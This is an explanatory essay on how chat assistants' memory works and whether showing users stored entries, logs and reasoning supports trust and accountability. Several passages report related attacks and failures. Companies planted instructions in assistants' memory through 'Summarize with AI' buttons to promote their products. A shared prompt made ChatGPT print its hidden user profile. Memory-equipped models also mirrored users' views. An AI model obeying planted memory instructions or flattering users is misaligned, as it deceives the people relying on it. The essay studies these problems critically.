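# Visibility into AI memory and decisions as a basis for trust and accountability

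## What is there to see in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, memory, tools and interface through which people use it. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the model is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces more text. The company that builds the model or the product is its provider. The organisation that uses it on customers, staff or the public, such as a bank with a support chatbot, is its deployer, though one firm can be both.

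Early chat assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in early 2024, and Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have since added their own versions, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a press report of May 2026. Before answering, many systems also search files, call other programs or write out intermediate reasoning. So a system can use something a person mentioned months ago and reach its output through steps the person never sees. A common proposal is to make the memory and the steps visible, so that people can trust such systems on good grounds and hold someone to account when the systems fail. How far that can work depends first on what there is to see.

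### Where a system keeps information

Information about a user can be held in the model's weights, in its context window or in an external store. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, uses this division for language models generally.

The weights are the numbers that training sets. What the model has learned is spread across them, so nobody can open the weights file and find the line about a given person. The context is the text that the model processes for one answer: the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents and search results. It has a maximum length, and the next session begins without it unless something outside the model carries the text over. Stored memory does this through entries in a file or database that remain available in later sessions.

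An inspector can check external memory stores far more easily than memory inside the model. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates external stores strongest for tracing an entry's origin, controlling who may use it and logging its deletion. It rates memory inside the model weakest for audit and deletion, since correcting it may take retraining. Personal information can still enter the model through training. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of the feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email and photos, states that Google trains on prompts and responses, and on summaries and inferences used in answering prompts. The model may therefore retain some trace of a conversation that no memory page can list.

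A system can't fit everything a user ever said into the context, so it has to select. Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in January 2026, and Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the selected text then joins the prompt and becomes part of the context. An external store can affect an answer only through the context, so a full copy of the context for one answer would contain every stored entry that could have affected that answer.

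### The memory cycle

Suppose a parent asks a chat assistant about symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) because their child seems to have them. The assistant wrongly attributes the symptoms to the parent. Weeks later, the parent asks for advice on being more productive, and the assistant bases its suggestions on attention difficulties the parent does not have.

The case is a reporter's illustration in Hindustan Times, not the story of a named person, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But Google's model did make this type of error in testing, according to Venkatachary, by attributing family members' interests to the user. A receipt for heavy metal tickets bought for a brother's birthday might lead it to suggest more concerts. Google's January 2026 launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a parent whose hundreds of photos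 from a golf course suggest a love of golf, when the parent loves the son who plays, not the game.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper on the security of such systems, write the cycle behind these errors in two lines:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

M is the set of entries in the store before the conversation. The user's input is U = (q, d), where q is a query and d is any material that comes with it. Here q is the question about symptoms, and d might be a letter from the child's school. The write step W takes U and M and produces the entries to add, if any. The sign ∪ means union, so the new store M' contains everything in M plus whatever W produced. Suppose W produces one entry, "has difficulty concentrating".

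The second line describes what happens weeks later. U' is the new input, the request for productivity advice. R is the retrieval step, which picks out entries in the store M' that look relevant to U'. G is the generation step, in which the model uses U' and the retrieved entries to write y, the answer that the parent reads.

Different parts of a system can write to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that in ChatGPT, the model issues the command to save. With a tool such as Mem0, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. The model that answers the parent then plays no part in saving the memory, and its written reasoning may contain no trace of it.

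The union sign is a simplification, because it only adds. Du (2026) stresses in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that a well-designed write step also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. In OpenAI's example for ChatGPT's newer memory, relayed in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, an entry about going to Singapore in July turns into one about having gone. Such updates are convenient for the user, but they complicate an investigation because the store someone opens today may differ from the one the system used last month.

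Du also notes that the system's answers shape what it writes next, and that one bad write can pollute the store for a long time. In the ADHD case, the productivity conversation is new material for W, which might add a second entry, "struggles to focus at work". That entry would look like independent confirmation of the original mistake, even though it came from that mistake.

### Stored, retrieved, influential

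The notation separates three questions about any answer y: what the store M' holds, which entries R passed to the model, and which of those entries influenced y.

A retrieved entry influenced the answer if the answer would have been different without it, all else being equal. To test this, one can generate the answer with all the retrieved entries, generate it again with only that entry removed, and compare the two. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a careful test repeats both versions many times.

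Knowing what a system has stored is not enough to know what it retrieved. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems, includes an example in which a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store held enough information to recover that condition. But when asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer entry about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". Anyone who had read the store beforehand would have expected the correct answer.

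Knowing what the system retrieved also doesn't show whether it affected the answer. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) had a model answer 1,540 questions about long conversations, both with retrieved entries in the prompt and with no memory. They tested nine combinations of storage and retrieval methods. Depending on the combination, the memory left the answer unchanged in 6.6 to 29.2 percent of questions. Even with the most precise combination, fewer than a third of the retrieved entries contained anything relevant to the question. The study used one model and one benchmark, with another language model as judge. Because it removed all retrieved entries at once, its results can't show which entry affected the answer. Irrelevant entries can also be harmful, as when the ADHD entry shapes the advice even though it has no bearing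 on what the parent needs.

Researchers disagree about where memory systems mostly go wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that retrieval failures affected 11 to 46 percent of all questions, and failures to use relevant entries only 4 to 8 percent. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested 13 configurations and found nearly the opposite. When systems failed, the needed evidence was retrievable about ten times more often than it was missing. The studies probably conflict partly because they define failures differently. Long and colleagues tested whether evidence was retrievable with a separate, simple retriever, not each system's own. If the system's retriever missed an entry that the separate one found, they counted the evidence as available but unused, where Yuan and colleagues would have counted a retrieval failure. It remains unclear how much each kind of failure contributes,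 but both happen often enough that inspecting the store is a poor way to tell what lay behind a particular answer.

A user cannot get around this by asking the assistant what it knows about them. The model generates its reply, like any other answer y, from whatever R picked out for that request, rather than copying out M'. According to Venkatachary, a known limitation of Gemini is that a user who asks may not see all of their information, because the system may not have retrieved it.

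Inferring from the advice which memories shaped it is no easier. The assistant might tell the parent to work in short blocks and put the phone in another room, but plenty of people with no ADHD entry would get the same suggestions. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Hindustan Times that memory "definitely steers" results and that "we don't really know how much". The article suggests switching memory off to see what changes, a manual version of Yuan and colleagues' comparison. This can show that memory matters, but not which memory. Even a parent who identifies the memory responsible may not have found its only copy. As of October 2026, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that the same information can be in the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps.

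### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can easily exist without the other. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, give the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, whose victims trusted him. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes the aim as alignment, meaning that people should trust the trustworthy and mistrust the untrustworthy.

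The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. A parent who checks the assistant's memory page, finds nothing odd and relies on its advice may have justified trust. But if the page left out the ADHD entry, that trust is not well-grounded.

Philosophers who write about trust mostly have people in mind, who can betray it, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints. For an AI system, it is enough to define trustworthiness as being reliable and competent for a given task, whether or not anybody trusts the system. A fuller definition, which adds a willingness to do what others count on, fits the company behind the system. On the philosophers' account, past some point, monitoring someone more closely also means trusting them less. Someone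 who inspects every record is doing without trust, which may be sensible.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to bad publicity and need only be possible.

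In the ADHD case, the actor is the provider, or a deployer if the assistant came through an employer. The software cannot be the actor because it has nothing to lose. The parent is a weak forum because they can complain, but usually only a regulator, a court or the press can attach consequences to the reply. Any forum also needs findings to judge. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Here, the facts include what the system stored and retrieved, and the question of causality is whether the entry shaped the advice.

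### Four kinds of record

Four kinds of record could supply such findings, and different people can get at them.

| Record | What it contains | What it bears on most | Who might look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory display | Saved entries, or a summary of them, on a settings page | Storage | User, provider |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model writes while working towards an answer | Influence, as a lead | User where the product shows it, deployer, provider |
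| Measurements of model internals | Readings of the computation inside the model as it produces an answer | Influence | Provider, or an outside auditor with access to the model |
| Activity log | Time-stamped inputs, tool calls, permissions and results | Retrieval, if the log covers it | Deployer, provider, auditor, court |

The memory display is the only one of these that the parent can count on finding without help. If it contains "has difficulty concentrating", they can spot the mistake and delete it. But the system may have stored the mistake even if the display doesn't show it. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users review a summary of what its newer memory system has put together, but Tom's Guide reports that the company acknowledges the summary may not capture everything.

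If a reasoning trace said that this user has trouble focusing, so shorter tasks would suit them, that would be a strong reason to suspect that the memory shaped the advice. A trace without such a line would not rule this out, because the text a model writes may not match what produced its output. A researcher with access to the model's internals could examine the computation itself, either by looking for signs that the stored entry contributed to the advice or by suppressing its effect and seeing whether the advice changes. The parent can't do any of this, and a deployer who rents the model from someone else usually can't either.

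An activity log could show where the error arose. If it shows the original question about the child, followed by an entry about the parent, the error arose in the write step W. If the entry correctly said that the user had asked about a child's ADHD, and the model misread it weeks later, the error arose in G. The parent gets the same bad advice either way, but the repair differs, and the company responsible may differ too, since one firm can supply the memory manager and another the model. A log of the retrieval would prove that the model received the entry, but not that the entry changed the answer. To test that, an auditor or a court's expert could use the exact input and entries in the log to run the request again without the ADHD entry, provided that the log still exists and the provider still has the same version of the model.

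## Why should visibility make anyone accountable?

Even if a log and a rerun prove that the ADHD entry shaped the advice, that proof doesn't make anyone answer to the parent. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can demand answers from the company, which a record doesn't provide. There are four arguments that visibility should still lead to accountability. Each requires different records, so a provider could keep the records needed for one and none of those needed for the others.

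### Reconstruction

Suppose the parent complains, and the provider replies that it has no way of telling what happened. The argument from reconstruction holds that accountability ends there:

1. To answer for a decision, an actor must be able to explain how it came about.
2. That takes a reconstruction of what went in, which stored entries the system used and which version of the model ran.
3. Nobody can reconstruct the decision of a deployed AI system unless the system kept a record at the time.
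4. So where no such record exists, nobody can answer for the decision.

The argument depends on an activity log that covers retrieval. A memory page isn't enough, because the stored memories may have changed since the system used them. Publishing the software isn't enough either. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, that source code and data aren't enough to replicate what a constantly changing system did. An investigator also needs to know how and when the system interacted with its surroundings.

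But the article mainly disputes the belief that disclosure brings accountability. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary. It isn't sufficient because a machine-learning system's code shows how the system learns, not the rule it learned from the data. Even someone who has read the rule can wonder whether it was applied in their case.

Disclosure isn't necessary, because cryptography offers a substitute. A commitment is a short string of data that someone computes from a file and publishes. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the file's owner can't swap in another file later, because only the original and its matching key will pass the check. A government agency might publish commitments to its decision rule, the facts of a case and the outcome. It can then add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the public verify that the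 committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed outcome, without revealing the rule or the private data. If somebody challenges the outcome, a court can order the agency to produce the original files and keys.

Kroll and colleagues say an agency has procedural regularity when it makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. Complete openness would fail in their example, the US diversity visa lottery, because a fair draw comes out differently each time, so nobody can check a result by running the draw again. The remedy is to record one random starting number from which the software calculates all the others. An AI assistant that picks its words partly at random is hard to check for the same reason, and in principle the same remedy would help.

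In the ADHD case, A would cover the model and its instructions, B the parent's request and the retrieved entries, and C the advice. The proof would succeed, because the model gave the advice it gives when an entry attributes poor concentration to the user. The mistake is in B, and someone has to open B to find it. Kroll and colleagues accept the general point that proving software matches its specification doesn't establish that the specification is lawful or sensible. The envelopes are useless unless the provider keeps their contents.

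So the objection shows that not everybody needs to see everything, but a record is still necessary. It also addresses a weakness in the argument, which is that whoever controls a log can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. A provider that published a cryptographic commitment to its log every day couldn't do this without being noticed. Whether zero-knowledge proofs are practical for a large language model is a separate question, and Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for certain applications.

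Another objection is that asking more of software than of people looks like a double standard, because people can't reconstruct their own decisions either. A doctor assessing a patient draws on years of associations that no colleague can inspect, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones behind her decision. Employers and courts often accept her account anyway.

Under this argument, an AI assistant would have to keep roughly the records that hospitals already expect from doctors: notes of what the patient said, what the doctor found and what she prescribed. Demanding a readout of the model's internals would be a double standard, since nobody needs to look inside a doctor's head to find a mistake. If she had written a child's symptoms in the parent's file, the notes would show it. A doctor can also be questioned at a hearing and lose her licence. Software can't, so a company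 has to answer for it, and the company needs records to do that.

However, an organisation that can't reconstruct a decision can still answer for using a system that made this impossible. Kroll and colleagues make this point in a footnote, where they treat fielding such a system, instead of one that people can interpret and govern, as a design decision. Kroll (2018) goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. If that's right, organisations have even less excuse for claiming that nobody could have known.

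### Correction

A reconstruction mostly serves investigators. The parent may care less about who was at fault than about getting the entry fixed, and here the reasoning is shorter:

1. A person can contest a stored statement, or a decision that rests on it, only if they can find out about it.
2. AI assistants store statements about people that those people never asked them to store.
3. So unless people can see these statements, most mistakes in them will stand.

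There is evidence for the middle step. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from eighty people, in which the system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked. The memory display matters most here because the parent can use it without help. To contest the productivity advice as well as the entry, they would need a list of what the assistant retrieved for that answer.

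*Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford's article on ten limits of transparency, argues that people can see something without having any power to change it. Exposing a corrupt practice may only make people more cynical if the practice continues. Transparency also relies on individuals to seek out the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters.

In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask its questions one at a time. The instruction appeared in several versions among the memory entries, but the assistant still didn't reliably follow it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, found in July 2025 that systems sometimes deleted memories on request and at other times could bring deleted ones back. Both reports are more than a year old and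 the products have since changed, but they show that being able to edit the list of memories doesn't necessarily give a user control over the assistant.

None of this undermines the argument that people must be able to see an entry to contest it, though seeing it is not enough. A provider that only displays entries mostly leaves the parent frustrated, because correcting one also requires an edit that reaches every copy, a way to check that retrieval has changed, and someone who must respond if it hasn't.

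Joshi wants users to be able to divide memory up, so that an assistant draws on health conversations only when someone asks for health advice. If the system sorted its conversations correctly, this would have kept the ADHD entry out of the productivity advice, even if the parent had never opened the memory page. The entry would still be false, and it would still do damage the next time the parent asked about their health.

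### Deterrence

An inspection can do some good even if it never takes place.

1. Companies take more care over what they expect outsiders to inspect, if a bad finding would cost them something.
2. Records let outsiders inspect what a system stored and did.
3. So companies that must keep records and hand them over will take more care.

*Seeing without knowing* traces the link between visibility and accountability to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held in the 1790s that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". O'Neill makes a more measured claim in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that managers know unwanted consequences will follow if the auditors express reservations about the accounts.

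A record deters misconduct only if an outsider can demand it and the company can't tidy it up beforehand. Activity logs, preferably with published commitments, are better suited to this than a settings page that the company writes itself. The inspector needn't read much of the record. Kroll and colleagues observe that when a tax examiner selects some returns at random, every evader faces an unknown risk, and that signs of evasion lose their value once the public knows them. A regulator of AI assistants could likewise sample logs without announcing what it would look for, since deterrence requires the inspector to keep some things secret.

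Expecting inspection can also make people worse at their jobs. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, looks back on two decades of growing audit in British public services. Performance indicators measured what was easy to measure. This gave schools a reason to choose easier exams and hospitals a reason to concentrate on the procedures that cut waiting lists fastest. Doctors complained that record-keeping left them less time to listen to patients. She foresaw "defensive medicine, defensive teaching and defensive policing".

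If regulators judged AI assistants by their memory pages, the easiest way for a company to look better would be to make the page shorter and blander, leaving entries such as "has difficulty concentrating" in another file. *Seeing without knowing* also describes the opposite tactic, in which an organisation required to disclose information releases so much that nobody finds what matters.

O'Neill wants more intelligent accountability, not less accountability, and she objects largely to targets. Software writes a log automatically, so it takes up no professional's time, and the log isn't a target until someone starts scoring it. Much then depends on what the inspector checks. If the inspector samples retrieved entries and asks users whether they are true, the company can do little except get the entries right. Counting how many users have opened their memory page will lead the company to add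 pop-ups that send them there. And if a bad finding has no consequences for the company, there's no reason to expect it to take extra care, however good the log is.

### Warranted trust

The arguments so far concern making companies answer, or behave. The remaining one is about the people who rely on them:

1. Trust is worth having only if it goes to something trustworthy.
2. To place it there, people need evidence of trustworthiness.
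3. What a system stores about people, and how it reaches its decisions, is such evidence.
4. So people who can see these things can better judge when to trust the system and when to refuse.

The first two steps come from O'Neill, who summarizes them as "trustworthiness before trust" in her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* In the 2009 lecture, she explains that nobody can produce trust directly because the other party gives or withholds it. Other people's trust is also poor evidence of trustworthiness, and she rejects the claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

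Any of the four kinds of record could serve, provided that it bears on the system's reliability or the company's honesty and that the person who relies on it can understand it. O'Neill is doubtful about these conditions. She told her audience that Britain had been raising standards of accountability for twenty or thirty years to improve trust, but that polls over the same period generally showed less trust. In *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth of her Reith Lectures, she adds that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception.

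The polls are weaker evidence than they look because, as O'Neill herself pointed out in 2002, people who tell pollsters they distrust an industry often go on drinking its water or taking its medicines. Falling trust also wouldn't count against the argument, because the goal is well-placed trust rather than more trust. If the parent finds the ADHD entry and then trusts the assistant less, the display has worked.

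The complaint that the evidence is often unusable still stands. Patients sign consent forms that they can't follow. School league tables are readable, but only because they treat marks in all subjects as equivalent. The parent can use a plain sentence on a memory page. Most people can't use a log of tool calls, so they would have to trust an auditor who had read it. O'Neill accepts that this chain of trust has no end. In her view, people need trust because guarantees are always incomplete.

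A more basic difficulty with the third step is that looking inside a system may be unnecessary if tests can establish how often it is right. Aspirin relieved patients' pain for most of a century before doctors knew how it worked. Surgeons had a clear rationale for radical mastectomy, that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, but clinical trials eventually refuted it. Someone who has to choose between a well-tested system and a well-explained one should usually choose the well-tested one.

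But a test only shows how a model performs under the conditions tested. In a well-known case, a model trained on hospital records predicted pneumonia deaths accurately and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from patients who were surviving because of it. More tests on the same records wouldn't have caught the problem, because the scores were right for those records. Somebody had to notice what the model had learned about asthma and know why it was misleading.

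Tests are therefore the better evidence when use resembles the test. But memory often makes use differ from the test, because no tester's account contains this parent's history.

### Accountability from the outside

Outcome testing, which means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, can also be a basis for penalties. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 example that involved no computer. When testers bargained for new cars using the same strategy, women and minorities received worse prices than white men, a disparity that could be measured without knowing what the salespeople were thinking.

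A regulator could examine an assistant in the same way. It might open a thousand accounts, ask about a child's ADHD symptoms in half of them, wait a few weeks and then ask for productivity advice in all of them. If the assistant treats the user as having ADHD noticeably more often in the accounts that mentioned a child, it is confusing parents with their children. The regulator would then have an error rate and possibly grounds for a fine, without needing logs or help from the provider.

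The parent would learn nothing about their own case. Kroll and colleagues stress that testing a system from outside reveals little about untested inputs, even ones only slightly different from those tested, or about why the outputs differ. The regulator's experiment couldn't show whether the memory manager or the model was at fault, so if two firms supply them, each can blame the other. Productivity advice also has no set of correct answers to check against. The experiment works only because it looks for one specific mistake, which somebody has to suspect first.

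Strict liability would settle the dispute over blame more bluntly, by making a company pay for the harm its product causes whether or not anybody was careless. The parent wouldn't have to prove what the engineers did wrong, and the provider would have a financial reason to find out for itself. This works well when a ladder collapses, because the injury and the broken ladder are both easy to see.

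The ADHD case has neither feature. The harm from a few weeks of unsuitable advice is hard to value in money and hardly worth a lawsuit, even if the same mistake affects thousands of people. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a claimant must normally still show that the product caused the harm. For that, the parent would again need the log and the rerun.

Courts can shift part of that burden. Kroll and colleagues mention a US federal rule that applies when a party loses electronic information after failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Under a broader presumption, added to strict liability, the company would bear the consequences of a missing log instead of the parent. But the presumption could apply only to records that the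 company should have kept, and somebody would still have to decide which records those are.

### When users get different answers

Public scrutiny usually relies on everyone getting the same information. If a newspaper misreports a vaccine trial, one reader who notices can alert the rest. When an assistant has a memory, its answer y = G(U', R(U', M')) depends on both the request U' and the memory store M', so two people who type the same request can get different answers. Checking one answer then establishes little about the other. This is a reason for visibility specific to memory, because if a public check of one answer doesn't cover the rest, some of the checking has to happen where the entries are stored.

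Researchers have observed some of these differences. Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State with thirty-eight people and several models, each with and without memory. Memory made the models' answers more likely to match what people wanted to hear, and the models also tended to mirror a user's political outlook. The sample was small, and according to the same article, no study as of April 2026 had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news.

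In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that thirty-one companies had tried to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons, using more than fifty different prompts. The prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A journalist who tested the assistant from a fresh account would not find the planted entry, because only people who had clicked such a button could have it.

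Those people may find it hard to notice. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, collects experiments on persuasion. In one randomised trial, a language model with personal information about its debating partners was significantly more likely to win their agreement. The experiments used fairly little information, such as demographic details, and an assistant's memory may hold far more. Ireri wants developers to explain what they store and how their systems retrieve it. That would help people understand how a system works in general, but it wouldn't show them how the system used their own entries.

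Outcome tests could cover many invented histories at once, as in the experiment with a thousand accounts, but they would reveal only the mistakes that testers thought to build in. A real store also contains whatever months of conversation and the assistant's own earlier errors have left there. Advice that varies from person to person can still be open to public oversight, as medicine is. Oversight of doctors works partly because each patient has a file, which the patient can ask to see and an inspector can sample. The equivalent for an assistant would be a store that each user can read, together with auditors who examine a sample of real stores with the users' permission. The parent could then recognise a false entry that an auditor may have no way of knowing is false, and the auditor could find out how many other parents have one like it.

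## What do chat assistants remember, and what do they show their users?

In 2024, ChatGPT users could read roughly what the model received from its memory. The model could use a tool named "bio" to save a note such as "is travelling to Singapore in July", and ChatGPT put the list of saved notes in the context of later conversations. The software developer Simon Willison got the model to print the tool's description that February, as he records in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*. A settings page showed the same notes and let the user delete them one by one.

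By late 2026, ChatGPT and its main competitors could also draw on past conversations, and some could use files and email. Much of this material never appears on the memory pages that users can view.

### From notes to a profile

According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of June 2026, the list missed a lot because the model wrote notes only during a conversation and only on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. (Requests can't have been the only cue, since ChatGPT had saved most entries in the study of eighty users without being asked.) The notes also went out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that evening and gets places open at five in the morning in Singapore.

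In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming. It writes memories from past chats, whether or not the user has asked ChatGPT to remember anything. Users could still browse the list of notes, but not what dreaming had written.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Simon Willison (2025) describes how he noticed the change. He uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The new picture had a sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay", the town in California where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in the town before.

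He then tried a prompt, shared by another user, that asks ChatGPT to print its profile of the user word for word. The output included his home town, his fondness for pelicans and his habit of double-checking figures. It also listed 25 percent of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 7 percent as bad. A model can garble text it repeats from its context, but the output fitted the findings of Johann Rehberger, who had investigated the feature and concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it at the start of every new one.

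Willison objects mainly to losing control of the context. He gets good results from language models by managing what goes into it, and he could no longer see everything in it. He didn't want a joke about pelicans to affect his work. The hidden profile also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to guess where a photo of his neighbourhood had been taken. He had to start again when he realised that the model could know the answer from earlier chats. Anyone who tests an assistant from their own account has this problem. Willison found the profile fairly sensible once he had read it, and took some comfort from that, but OpenAI had given him no page where he could read it.

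OpenAI released a new version of dreaming on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). The new version is the basis of the whole memory system, whereas the earlier one, according to OpenAI, had never worked well enough without the list. Paying users in the United States got the new version first. By October, OpenAI had extended it to more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian press report.

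The background process now combines information from many conversations into a profile and revises it over time. When a user sends a request, ChatGPT looks for relevant context if that seems likely to improve the answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, memory can also shape the wording of a web search. So a parent who asks for productivity advice might get an answer based on pages ChatGPT found by searching for productivity tips for people with ADHD. The advice could then reflect the mistaken entry even if the model never referred to that entry while writing.

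The user can read a summary of the profile, with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel. This partly answers Willison's complaint, because the user now has a page to open. But OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. The company doesn't define "unsuitable", so the parent can't tell whether a guess about their health would count.

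### The price of staying current

A list of notes mostly grows by addition, which is why the memory cycle had the form M' = M ∪ W(U, M). OpenAI hasn't published the details of dreaming, but in the same notation it works roughly like this:

M' = D(M, H, t)

H is the user's chat history, t is the date, and D is the background process. The output of D replaces the old store M instead of adding to it.

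Replacing the store keeps it current but makes statements harder to trace. Suppose H contains the question about the child's ADHD, a complaint about a noisy office and the request for productivity advice. D might combine them into "has attention difficulties and works best somewhere quiet". The first half is false, the second is true, and neither appears in that form in any conversation. With a list, the parent would find a separate entry, "has difficulty concentrating", which the system wrote on a particular day in response to a particular message, and could delete it without losing anything else.

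A synthesised memory has an advantage even for someone who cares only about accuracy. If the parent later mentions taking their child to an ADHD assessment, D might work out that the symptoms were the child's and correct the profile. On a list, the false entry would probably remain until someone deleted it, and most people rarely check their list.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT scored much higher with the synthesised memory in OpenAI's own tests. It recalled facts about the user correctly in 41.5 percent of cases with the 2024 list, 67.9 percent with the 2025 combination of list and dreaming, and 82.8 percent with the 2026 system. Its score for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. On questions whose correct answer changes over time, its score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

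These are OpenAI's results for its own product, and if newer models ran the newer memory systems, some of the gain may have come from the models. The tests it describes measure whether ChatGPT uses the right memory when a question calls for it. OpenAI doesn't describe any test of how often ChatGPT brings a memory into an answer where it doesn't belong, which is the parent's problem, or of how much of the profile the summary shows.

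A provider could keep a synthesised memory current and still make it traceable. Many statements in the profile that Willison extracted in 2025 already had rough dates, such as "discussed between June 2024 and October 2024". OpenAI could also link each sentence in the summary to the chats behind it. These links would be less neat than those for a list, because one sentence may have ten sources, but the parent could still see that the ADHD conversation was one of the sources.

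### Claude's separate topics

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at first searched past conversations and now stores memories as separate entries. Willison described the first design in September 2025 in *Claude Memory*, drawing on work by Shlok Khemani. Each conversation started with no information about the user in the context. If the user referred to an earlier chat, the model could call one tool to search past conversations or another to fetch recent ones. It worked from the original text of those conversations and kept no profile of the user.

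That same week, Anthropic announced a memory summary for business customers. The system updated it every 24 hours and added it to every new conversation outside a project, which is a separate workspace with its own memory. Users could read and edit the summary, which pleased Willison.

Anthropic has since replaced this summary for most users, according to its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of 31 August 2026. Claude now saves information under separate topics during a conversation instead of summarising afterwards. Users can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, these controls had arrived over the preceding weeks. Some business customers still had the older summary.

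By default, Claude doesn't save information about health, religion, politics or other sensitive topics. The ADHD entry might therefore never exist, if the system recognised "has difficulty concentrating" as health information. Users can lift this restriction, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic also lists information that Claude never saves, even on request, including criminal history and immigration status.

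Google stated in January 2026 that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about health, though it will discuss the subject if the user asks. This safeguard limits what the generation step G may do with information it can already access, whereas Anthropic's default limits what the write step W may save. Users can check a limit on saving more easily, because a health entry that shouldn't exist can show up on the memory page. To check a limit on use, they would have to notice the assumption in an answer.

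### Gemini's connected apps and Copilot's merged notes

Google gave paying Gemini subscribers a feature that draws on their past chats in February 2025, according to the company's announcement (Citron, 2025). Free users started getting it a year later, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). In January 2026, Google also let US subscribers connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini, with these connections off by default.

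An assistant can use personal information from connected apps without keeping it in a memory store that somebody could open and read. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches the user's email for the booking and for past restaurant reservations, then combines what it finds. It may also infer something as it answers, such as that the user likes seafood. The emails stay in the inbox, where the user can read them, but the inference may exist only in the context for that answer. If the school had emailed the parent about the child's attention, Gemini could make the same mistake as in the ADHD case without a saved memory.

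Until November 2026, users had no direct way to see what Gemini had learned from their chats, according to Infobae's *La nueva función Memory de Gemini permite ver y borrar* (2026). Google then introduced a Memory summary, which lists details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and lets users rewrite or delete any line. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* adds that Gemini keeps a dated history of the user's changes, which would help someone show later what an entry used to contain.

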